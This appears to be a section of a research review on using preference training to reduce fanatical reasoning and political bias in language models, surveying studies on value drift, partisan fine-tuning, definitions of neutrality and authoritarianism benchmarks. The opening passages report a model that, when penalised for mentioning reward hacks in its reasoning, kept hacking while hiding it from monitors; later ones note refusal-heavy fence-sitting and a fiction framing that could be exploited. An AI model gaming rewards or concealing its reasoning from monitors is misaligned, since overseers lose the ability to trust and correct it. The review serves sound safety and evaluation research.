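Google later reported a reinforcement learning run in which a penalty for reward hacks mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.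 The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who read only the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

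Traces may become less revealing even without such penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pre-training helps models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. A trace that looks fair is therefore weaker evidence of fair reasoning when the model is more capable.

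In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) suggest rewarding a reasoning trace for how much information it gives about the model's output, without using a judge to assess whether its content is good. They tested this on three models whose traces had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The method could make a model's fanaticism easier to see, but it would not make the model balanced.

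### Whether DPO would cause the same concealment

Google's result comes from reinforcement learning. In that run, hacks still earned a reward but mentioning them lowered the score, so hacks the model didn't mention scored best. The model could produce one of these by chance and then learn to produce more.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs lacks part of this mechanism. The model does not try out new outputs, and if the rejected answers are fanatical as well as the rejected reasoning, the pairs do not reward reaching a fanatical conclusion without stating the reasoning behind it. Concealment therefore seems less likely, though no published work appears to have tested this.

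Some designs would bring the risk back. If two traces differ but lead to the same mild answer, the loss rewards only the cleaner wording. Likelihood displacement could then move probability to traces that rely on the fanatical premise without stating it. An adversarial loop is riskier, because the judge could rate a new trace with hidden hatred as balanced, and that trace could become a chosen example. AW-DPO also uses a judge to score newly written traces, so a developer should check whether the method leads to concealment before applying it to fanaticism.

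The choice of pairs might reduce the risk. A chosen trace could openly state a tempting fanatical argument and explain why it fails, and some rejected traces could reach a slanted conclusion while leaving out the real reason for it. Such pairs would be less likely to teach the model merely to avoid mentioning fanatical ideas. This is an inference from the reinforcement learning results, and the approach would work only if the people writing the pairs knew the real reason.

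### Testing for fair reasoning rather than fair writing

Reading traces cannot settle whether a model reasons more fairly, because training has acted on that same text. The alternative is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several such tests on multiple-choice questions about science and logic in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, replaced the trace with meaningless symbols, or paraphrased its first part. If the answer depends on the trace, the first three changes should affect the answer and the paraphrase should not.

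They then used the tests to make training data. A model wrote several traces for each question, and the traces that did best and worst on one test became the chosen and rejected examples. After SFT or DPO towards one of the four tests, models improved on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training towards a different test, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters, improved results on other tests more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. A developer should therefore use several tests and keep some of them out of training.

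A tester could edit the trace on land reform to say that harvests had collapsed in the first districts. If the model's answer depends on its reasoning, the model should become less favourable to the reform, whichever side it started on. The tester could also mention in the prompt that the user belongs to a landowners' association. If the recommendation changes and the trace never mentions the association, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer.

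Another test would start the trace with a few fanatical sentences and let the model continue. A model that had learned only to avoid writing such sentences might continue the fanatical reasoning, while one with a deeper preference should reject it and change course. Testers could also turn the trace off, as Ri and colleagues did, and ask for decisions without an argument, such as how much compensation to pay two owners who differ only in their politics. Unequal amounts would reveal a bias that fair wording might hide.

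The most informative experiment would train separate copies of one model on pairs of arguments, pairs of reasoning traces, or pairs containing both, and compare them with an untrained copy. If training on traces made the traces fairer but left the compensation decisions as unequal as before, the model would have learned only to write more fairly.

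## Whether preference pairs change a model's values

Training on preference pairs can change how a model's answers sound without changing the positions they take. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models' positions repeatedly during SFT and then during preference training. SFT set most of the values the models expressed, and ordinary preference data changed them much less. But when the two answers in each pair took opposite sides, DPO often changed the models' positions a great deal.

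### Measuring a change in values

Bhatia and colleagues infer a model's values from its stances, the positions it takes when a question calls for a judgement. They began with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. They removed the purely factual ones, had GPT-4o reword the rest as questions, and sampled 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty, for a total of 550 questions.

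At each test, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or did neither, and gave a probability for each option. Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic *T* gives *v*(*T*)ₛ, the model's average probability of expressing stance *s*. Two measures describe how it changes:

- **Drift magnitude** is *v*(*T*)ₛ after a phase of training minus *v*(*T*)ₛ before it. If the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the magnitude is 0.38, or 38 percentage points.
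- **Drift time** is the share of the training phase that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point, where "close" means within the 95% confidence interval.

The judge, GPT-4o, seems fairly reliable at this task. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its labels on 93% of 25,000 answers.

### What SFT did

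Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote.

The models' stances shifted early in training toward those in the data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral answers by 38 points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely affected neutral answers but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political values.

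Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A model could therefore tend to avoid taking a position even before preference training, and a high neutral score would not show that it reasons well.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports similar evidence from much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of harmful answers, excessive refusals and cheating, these models scored much like the finished versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families, and it tested safety rather than political values. Still, both studies suggest that a developer who wants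 balanced reasoning should put good examples into SFT as well as into preference pairs.

### Why ordinary preference data did little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two standard preference datasets of about 61,000 pairs each. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a neutral stance, in percentage points.

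| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

They describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for most of them, but a fall of 24 points is more than half the 38-point change during SFT. Every figure is negative, so the training made the model somewhat more willing to take a side. With PPO and SimPO, the neutral answers were replaced almost entirely by supportive ones. With DPO, opposition to immigration and to action on climate change each rose by 10 points, while support hardly changed.

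The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets. They treated each answer's three stance probabilities as a point in space and measured the gap as the distance between the two points. For most pairs, this distance was very small. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the pairs carried little information about which position to take.

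### What happened with a wide value gap

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired answers that differ widely in the values they express. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two standard datasets, once as a strong supporter and once as a strong opponent. They labeled the supporting answer as chosen in one experiment and swapped the labels in the other, leaving the text unchanged.

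The next table averages their results over the 11 topics. It shows how much the probability of the chosen stance rose, in percentage points.

| Model and SFT data | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Oppose | 1 | 23 | 0 |
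| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |

DPO moved the models towards the chosen stance in every row. Its largest effect was on abortion, where the WildChat-trained Llama model's support rose by 84 points with one set of labels and its opposition by 90 points with the other. In both cases nearly all the change came from neutral answers. Across all topics, DPO reduced this model's neutral answers by about 40 points whichever side the labels favoured.

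Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to take, but moves the model only part of the way towards a stance it rarely takes. The Qwen model fits this description. On immigration, its support rose by 56 points when the labels favoured support, while its opposition rose by only 16 when they favoured opposition. The Llama model fits less well, since its support rose by 53 points and its opposition by 46.

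They attribute the pattern to DPO's learning signal, which they say is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely. But DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, because every margin begins at zero. A simpler explanation is that a rare stance's probability must rise more before the stance appears in the model's answers, as with the balanced answer in the earlier revolutionary example.

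They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, because it penalises movement away from the reference model. That holds for the models trained on WildChat, but after training on Alpaca, PPO raised the Llama model's opposition by an average of 36 points, more than DPO did. These Alpaca figures may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same drift magnitudes for Qwen-3-4B, and at least one of the two sets must be a copying error.

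A difference in learning rate also weakens the comparison between algorithms. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's small effect to its loss, whose signal fades once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. They varied that margin, PPO's penalty and DPO's β, but the learning rate remains a possible explanation. The results show that DPO can change stances substantially, but not that it is inherently better at this than PPO or SimPO.

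The results for racism were the reverse of what the training was meant to produce. The WildChat-trained Llama model's measured support for racism fell by 7 points when the chosen answers were meant to support it and rose by 18 when they were meant to oppose it. Perhaps Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did not really defend racism when told to, or perhaps GPT-4o counted answers that took racism seriously as "supporting" it. The researchers checked 100 random pairs and found that the answers followed their instructions, but few of those pairs would have been about racism. Hatred of an out-group is one of the three fanatical traits, so a developer should check both the rejected answers and the judge on this kind of material.

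### The value gap in fanatical and balanced pairs

The fanatical and balanced answers in a pair can share some values and differ sharply on others. In the worked example, both answers support land reform, but they take nearly opposite positions on whether the state may kill landowners who resist. They also differ on whether evidence could count against the reform and whether landowners deserve a hearing.

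If Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is right, DPO on such pairs should change the model's attitudes to violence, doubt and opponents but have little effect on its view of land reform. This is an inference, but it is the most encouraging one from the political experiments. It is also a reason to write pairs specifically for this purpose. Two helpful answers in a general preference dataset will seldom differ in these attitudes, so adding more ordinary pairs would probably not help.

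The number of pairs needed may be manageable, since fewer than 10,000, used three times each, were enough to change the stances of small models. However, a chatbot that already opposes killing landowners when asked directly has little room to improve on such questions, so the training prompts would need to cover cases where it still reasons fanatically.

DPO made neutral answers rarer even though Bhatia and colleagues' pairs contained no neutral answers that could be labelled as worse. If every balanced answer in a fanaticism dataset reached a firm conclusion, the model might likewise start to take sides on questions where it should say that the evidence is unclear. Some chosen answers should therefore leave the question open and explain why.

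### Using the same method to create partisans

Swapping the labels turned the same text into training for the opposite view. Other researchers have used DPO to make models partisan deliberately. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to lean right or left. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning forums on Reddit. Llama-3-70B removed unsuitable posts. For each remaining post, it wrote a matching instruction, one answer that fitted the intended ideology and one that opposed it. This produced 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

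During training, Agiza and colleagues asked the models about their ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The models also took the Political Compass test, which places people on an economic axis and a social one. DPO moved the models in the intended direction on both measures.

The study charts DPO and SFT models separately, so DPO's results can be seen on their own. It doesn't show which method works better, because the SFT models were trained on social media posts and the DPO models on more polished writing by Llama-3-70B. The study also measures ideology with only four distinct questions, which is a narrow test.

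One of the right-leaning pairs is nearly the opposite of what the proposal suggests. Its instruction is a question about how the model makes sure that its sources on geopolitical history are credible. The chosen answer is to rely on "institutions that share my values", while the rejected answer is to cross-check several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. The pair favours conservative sources, and it also rewards trusting one's own side over testing a claim. Agiza and colleagues did not measure whether their models became more dogmatic.

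In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) tried to train neutrality out of a model. They wanted to simulate negotiations between Flemish political parties after the 2019 election, and ordinary chatbots were too agreeable to represent the parties. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write questions that a citizen might ask, based on passages from each party's manifesto. The chosen answer to each question defended the party's policy in the first person, while the rejected answer either argued from an opposing ideology or was deliberately non-committal.

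SFT on the chosen answers first taught a copy of Gemma 3 to speak as the party. DPO on the pairs was then meant to stop it from falling back into neutrality under pressure. During negotiations, a retrieval system also gave the model up to five relevant manifesto passages.

Van Mulders and colleagues did not measure what DPO contributed. Their results concern the simulated coalition agreements, in which the largest party, N-VA, had the most influence in all three runs. About 46% of the provisions they assessed matched the real 2019 agreement at least in part. SFT or the manifesto passages could have produced any of these results, and the researchers leave tests that remove one component at a time to future work. The study is still evidence that people want to use DPO this way.

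To discourage fence-sitting, a developer would use evasive answers as some of the rejected examples, as Van Mulders and colleagues did. The developer's training data would then differ from theirs only in the chosen answers, which would be balanced rather than partisan. If those "firm but balanced" answers were slightly one-sided, the training could produce a mild version of the partisans in the simulation.

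DPO can also move models towards neutrality. Panchagnula and colleagues used it to make political summaries less biased, and all five of their models improved. Since the method works in either direction, outsiders would need to see the pairs to know what a developer had used it for.

### More than two positions

Moving a model from the political left to the right is a coarser change than moving it from fanatical to reasonable pursuit of the same goal, and there is some evidence that training has trouble with fine differences.

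Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained models to represent five positions in US politics: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. They used SFT without preference pairs. The training data included party manifestos, rankings of political statements, and politicians' statements sorted by the politicians' bill sponsorship records.

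The Progressive-Left and Center models were on average 7.38 points apart on the Political Compass's economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. Instructions alone had separated them by only 2.44. Neighbouring positions were still hard to tell apart, as the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing models differed by about 1.0 point and the two right-wing models by about 1.9, and neither difference was statistically significant.

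Those neighbours differ partly in their attitude to compromise. Paschalides and colleagues describe the Progressive-Left as demanding immediate, uncompromising reform and the Left-Wing as pursuing similar goals in stages. This is closer to the contrast in the proposal than the usual one between left and right. But the test measures which policies a person supports, not how far they would go to achieve them, so it could have missed a real difference. Preference pairs might also do better than SFT here because they can show the two neighbours side by side.

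An earlier study, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024), used preference pairs to teach a model many positions at once. It drew on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for a voting advice website. Each prompt named a party, a language and a political question. The chosen answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same question by a candidate from another party. The same comment could therefore be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another.

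The researchers tried DPO and RLHF first, but found the output unsatisfactory on a quick reading. They had not tuned the settings, so this says little about either method. They chose odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model:

loss = −log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − λ log σ(log[odds(*y*⁺ | *x*) / odds(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

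Stammbach and colleagues compared the models' answers with candidates' real comments using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are (higher is better). Llama 3 scored 0.08 before training, 0.38 after SFT and 0.64 after ORPO. Human annotators preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, mostly because those answers were more accurate. When annotators based their choice on nuance, they preferred the ORPO model's answers only 44% of the time.

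Stammbach and colleagues also used this model to produce balanced overviews. The model answered a question once for each party, and GPT-4o summarised the answers. In their example, a question about equal opportunities in education, the summary was more balanced and accurate than one built from an untrained model's answers. The balance came from combining partisan answers, none of which had to be balanced itself. The method suits a reader who wants to know what the parties think, but it would not teach a model to reason fairly when it has to reach its own conclusion.

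Their way of labelling could still help with the proposal. A developer could mark a fanatical speech as better when a novelist asks for one, and a balanced answer as better when a user asks for advice. The model might then learn to keep portraying fanatics without reasoning like them. No one has tested this, and a user could try to exploit it by presenting a request for propaganda as fiction.

### What a stance leaves out

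These studies mostly measure which side a model takes, but fanaticism is about how the model reaches that position and what it would do next. Bhatia and colleagues' judge would label both answers about land reform "support", so a model could move from one kind of answer to the other without any recorded drift. Its "neutral" category similarly groups refusals with careful discussions that end in uncertainty. To detect a change in fanaticism, the judge would need separate questions about each trait, such as whether the answer accepts killing people who resist.

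Most of the models are also small. Bhatia and colleagues' detailed results come from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Agiza and colleagues' from models with 7 and 8 billion. A larger model's views may be harder to change, or it may learn a distinction from fewer pairs. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent political bias, though. When Panchagnula and colleagues gave slanted prompts to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its neutrality score fell from 4.40 to 1.30 with the liberal prompt and 2.00 with the conservative one. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were not much lower, at 1.11 and 1.29.

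Even a large change in stance may leave much of the model unchanged. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (keeping the best of several answers for further training). Given "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote that it would be a disaster, while the post-trained model described it neutrally.

Tam had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the finished model's internal activations that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She then measured both models' positions along this direction on 84 new prompts. The positions covered a range of 1.75 in the original model and 0.40 in the finished model. The direction still existed after post-training, and pushing the model along it could bring partisan text back, though the text sometimes reflected the opposite side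 from the one expected.

Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its answers without erasing it. But Tam found the direction in the finished model, so the original model's scores along it may not measure partisanship, and the study can't separate DPO's effect from that of the other methods. Althaus and colleagues want models to understand fanatical movements, so keeping knowledge of fanaticism would not in itself be a failure. The problem would be a model that writes balanced answers but can easily be pushed back into fanatical reasoning, and its stances on ordinary questions would not reveal that.

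## Measuring and rewarding balance

Training a model on pairs of fanatical and balanced answers requires a definition of balance, both for the judge that labels the pairs and for the developer who checks whether the model has become more balanced. Researchers have proposed several definitions, mostly for political questions, and these can favour different answers to the same prompt.

### Definitions of balance

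In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) rejects the simplest idea of balance, that a model should leave people's opinions unchanged. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but the model would then have to hide good evidence, or argue against it, whenever that evidence might change someone's mind.

Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly represents their view along with the others. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

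Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula and tested it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers on the frontier, the definition picks the one that minimises the gap:

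|*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

The test covered 20 disputed issues in US politics, including abortion and gun control. Five chatbots answered questions based on Reddit posts. GPT 5.4 also wrote some answers that argued for one side and others that gave each side a short paragraph. Each of the 7,434 participants rated four answers. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side | Gap |
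|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Grok's ordinary answers and GPT's two-sided answers both had a gap of 0.01, but both sides preferred GPT's. The definition therefore needs the frontier, because without it an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as ideal. The two-sided answers were best by this definition on 60% of the issues, and on average they lost less than 10% of the approval that people gave to answers arguing their own side.

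People rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as two-sided ones. Raters from one camp would therefore often miss a bias in their own favour, which is another reason to recruit raters from opposing camps.

Phan and colleagues define balance as consistency. They give a model matched requests, such as one about Barack Obama and one about Ronald Reagan, and compare the tone, scrutiny and helpfulness of the two answers. By this standard, a strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias. In their example, someone who hates cats isn't biased against them if they hate all animals equally.

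Accuracy is another standard. If the evidence favours one side, a balanced answer should follow the evidence, even if the other side disapproves. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality cannot be fully achieved and is not always desirable. A developer therefore has to decide which of these standards matters most for a given question.

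### A case where the definitions disagree

Suppose a government breaks up large estates in ten districts, and careful surveys find that harvests fell in nine of them. A user asks whether the reform raised harvests.

Suppose a user asks whether a land reform raised harvests, and the accurate answer is no. Equal treatment could still require the model to give equal help to one user who wants an essay arguing that harvests rose and another who wants one arguing that they fell, although one essay would mislead its readers. The answer with the highest equal approval depends on the raters. Committed reformers might reject a plain no, and landowners might reject any hint that the matter is open. That answer could then be one that gives each side a paragraph without saying which is right.

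That answer would be false balance, which Phan and colleagues define as giving equal time and weight to unequal arguments. They count it as a form of political bias because it gives a fringe view undue legitimacy.

A model can, however, be fair without giving both sides equal weight, by holding them to the same standard of evidence. It would then have reported a rise in harvests just as plainly if the surveys had shown one. The surveys don't settle whether giving families their own land is worth the lower harvests. A balanced answer could state the fall as a fact, explain the disagreement about values, and still say which side has the better case.

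Stray also bases fairness on the equal dignity of the people who hold different views, and denies that it assumes the views are equally good. A model asked about the shape of the Earth could normally just say it is round. If the user believes the Earth is flat, the model could include the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the user would find the arguments against it more convincing.

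Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. They expect their definition to encourage accuracy on factual questions too, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this for future work, and their expectation could prove wrong if people object to unwelcome facts as strongly as to misleading claims. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, such as a participant who complained about a two-sided answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

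Fanaticism raises the harder problem of deciding who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer can represent *k* positions in a population of *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views should be represented. An answer with room for four positions would then include a fanatical movement supported by a quarter of the population. The researchers largely accept this result because they think factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy itself, but they would exclude cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

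Even so, a developer who used approval alone to label training pairs would let the fanatics help decide what counts as balanced. Approval is better suited to checking that a balanced answer describes its opponents fairly, and is a poor test of whether the answer's own reasoning is sound.

### Tests of authoritarian attitudes

No known benchmark measures fanaticism as Althaus and colleagues define it. The nearest ones measure authoritarianism. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for right-wing authoritarianism. This concept from psychology combines support for harming people when a proper authority approves (aggression), acceptance of authority and obedience to it (submission), and strong commitment to traditional norms (conventionalism). Despite its name, it does not refer to support for conservative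 parties.

The benchmark has three kinds of test:

- **Questionnaires.** The model responds to statements from 15 existing surveys, either by choosing a level of agreement or by writing a free answer that three judge models rate.
- **Scenarios.** The model reads 120 short situations and chooses one of five ways to act in each.
- **Realistic requests.** The model carries out 1,000 neutrally worded writing tasks on political issues, and a judge model checks whether it endorses any of the three parts of authoritarianism without enough criticism.

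Results differed greatly between the tests. The table shows how often, as a percentage, four of the models gave an authoritarian response on aggression, the part closest to fanatical violence.

| Model | Questionnaires, fixed options | Questionnaires, free answers | Scenarios | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.2 | 9.6 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
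| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.3 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.0 | 20.7 | 55.0 | 2.8 |
| Random choice | 45.2 | not applicable | 40.0 | not applicable |

Gemini almost never agreed with an aggressive statement, but it chose an authoritarian action in more than a third of the scenarios. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models to avoid aggression, but that this training didn't carry over because the scenarios were too unlike the training examples. Paired examples could have the same weakness if they were all arguments and none asked the model to choose an action.

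Multiple-choice questionnaires did not predict how models behaved on realistic requests. The correlation was 0.01, compared with 0.65 for free-form answers and 0.56 for scenarios. The two higher figures are very uncertain because they come from only 14 models. Still, a low score on a multiple-choice questionnaire would be poor evidence that the proposed training had worked.

The judges also made many mistakes. On free answers, the three judges together caught only 38% of authoritarian responses and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula, in which *p̂* is the share of responses that the judges flag and *p* is the estimated true share:

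*p* = (*p̂* − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flag 10% of responses, the estimate is 20%. This correction works for an average over many responses, but it can't identify which responses the judges missed. A judge that is good enough to estimate a rate could therefore be much too weak to label preference pairs, where every fanatical answer it misses might become the chosen response.

Ordinary preference training seems to have had little effect on authoritarianism in Olmo 3, an open model. Einwiller and colleagues tested it after pre-training, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its rate of authoritarianism on realistic requests stayed about the same through the last three stages, and its rate on fixed-option questionnaires was higher after each of them than after pre-training. Olmo's developers were not training it against authoritarianism, so these results provide little evidence about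 pairs written for that purpose.

The language of the test also affects how authoritarian a model's answers are. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin. Its first test was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire scored from 1 (least authoritarian) to 6 (most authoritarian). In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86, above the midpoint of 3.5.

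They then asked the models 39 questions about each of the current leaders of 197 countries. In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders more favourably than authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, this gap was smaller for six of the eight. On a scale from −1 to 1, DeepSeek V3's average rating of democratic leaders was 0.20 in both languages, but its average rating of authoritarian leaders was 0.02 in English and 0.15 in Mandarin.

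Finally, the researchers asked the models to name role models from 222 nationalities. About 36% of the political figures the models named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. Some of the models may have taken "role model" to mean an important historical figure. When the researchers defined the term in the prompts for three of the models, those models named authoritarian figures less often, but still named some. A developer who wrote all the training pairs in English should check whether the model also reasons in a balanced way in other languages.

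### Which fanatical traits the tests reach

Neither study was designed to measure the three fanatical traits, but the tests' content shows roughly how much of each trait they cover.

| Test | Dogmatic certainty | Hatred of an out-group | Readiness to use any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen authoritarianism questionnaires | Yes | Yes | Only approved force |
| Scenarios and realistic requests | No | Only as approved harm | Only approved force |
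| F-scale | In part | In part | Only punishment |
| Leader ratings and role models | No | No | No |

The questionnaires in *AuAu* include a dogmatism scale, with a statement that divides people into those on the side of truth and those against it. Other questionnaires contain antisemitic and xenophobic statements, and one includes the claim that some people "must be hated because of the things they stand for". These statements are useful for finding dogma and hatred if the model answers in its own words, because its choices among fixed options are weak evidence of how it behaves in realistic situations.

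None of the tests measures readiness to use any means. Authoritarian aggression is force that an authority approves, but a fanatic may want to overthrow the authorities. A revolutionary who would kill every landowner in defiance of the state could score low on submission and conventionalism, and the aggression statements might not detect this violence either. A test for the proposal would have to vary who orders the violence, whom it harms and what cause it serves, and check whether the model's answers set any limit on it.

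The tests also measure each trait separately and don't check how a model responds to counter-evidence, such as a report that harvests collapsed after a land reform the model had supported.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues both measured balance and trained a model for it. Their method, Political Consistency Training, targets bias that is hard to see in any single answer. For example, a model might criticise Christianity at length but refuse a matching request about Islam.

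The test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the model receives matching requests to describe both topics as good, bad, right or wrong. One judge reads the two answers together and scores sentiment consistency by looking for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats for only one side. A second judge rates the helpfulness of each answer separately, and these ratings give a score for helpfulness consistency.

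The training used about 500 prompts for each goal, based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The helpfulness prompts asked how good or bad a particular position, policy or person was. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward ran from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

The sentiment prompts were more open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between these two anchors, with the highest reward at the midpoint, and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was the product of the two scores:

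reward = *r*_balance × *r*_helpful

| | Broken text (*r*_helpful = 0) | Fence-sitting (*r*_helpful = 1) | Helpful (*r*_helpful = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly slanted (*r*_balance = 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Slightly slanted (*r*_balance = 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (*r*_balance = 4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Fence-sitting means avoiding a useful answer through hedges, refusals or an empty survey of both sides. When the two scores are multiplied, a perfectly even fence-sitting answer earns 4, a third of the maximum. If they were added, it would earn 5 out of 7, and the reward for being useful would be much weaker.

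Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 produced the percentage scores below.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
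| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 24.4 |

The trained model beat every current model in the study on both measures. It also had the highest average of the two scores when the researchers repeated the evaluation with judges from three other companies, although its sentiment score fell to 45.2% with the strictest judge. On a separate set of paired requests from Anthropic, with quite different wording, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

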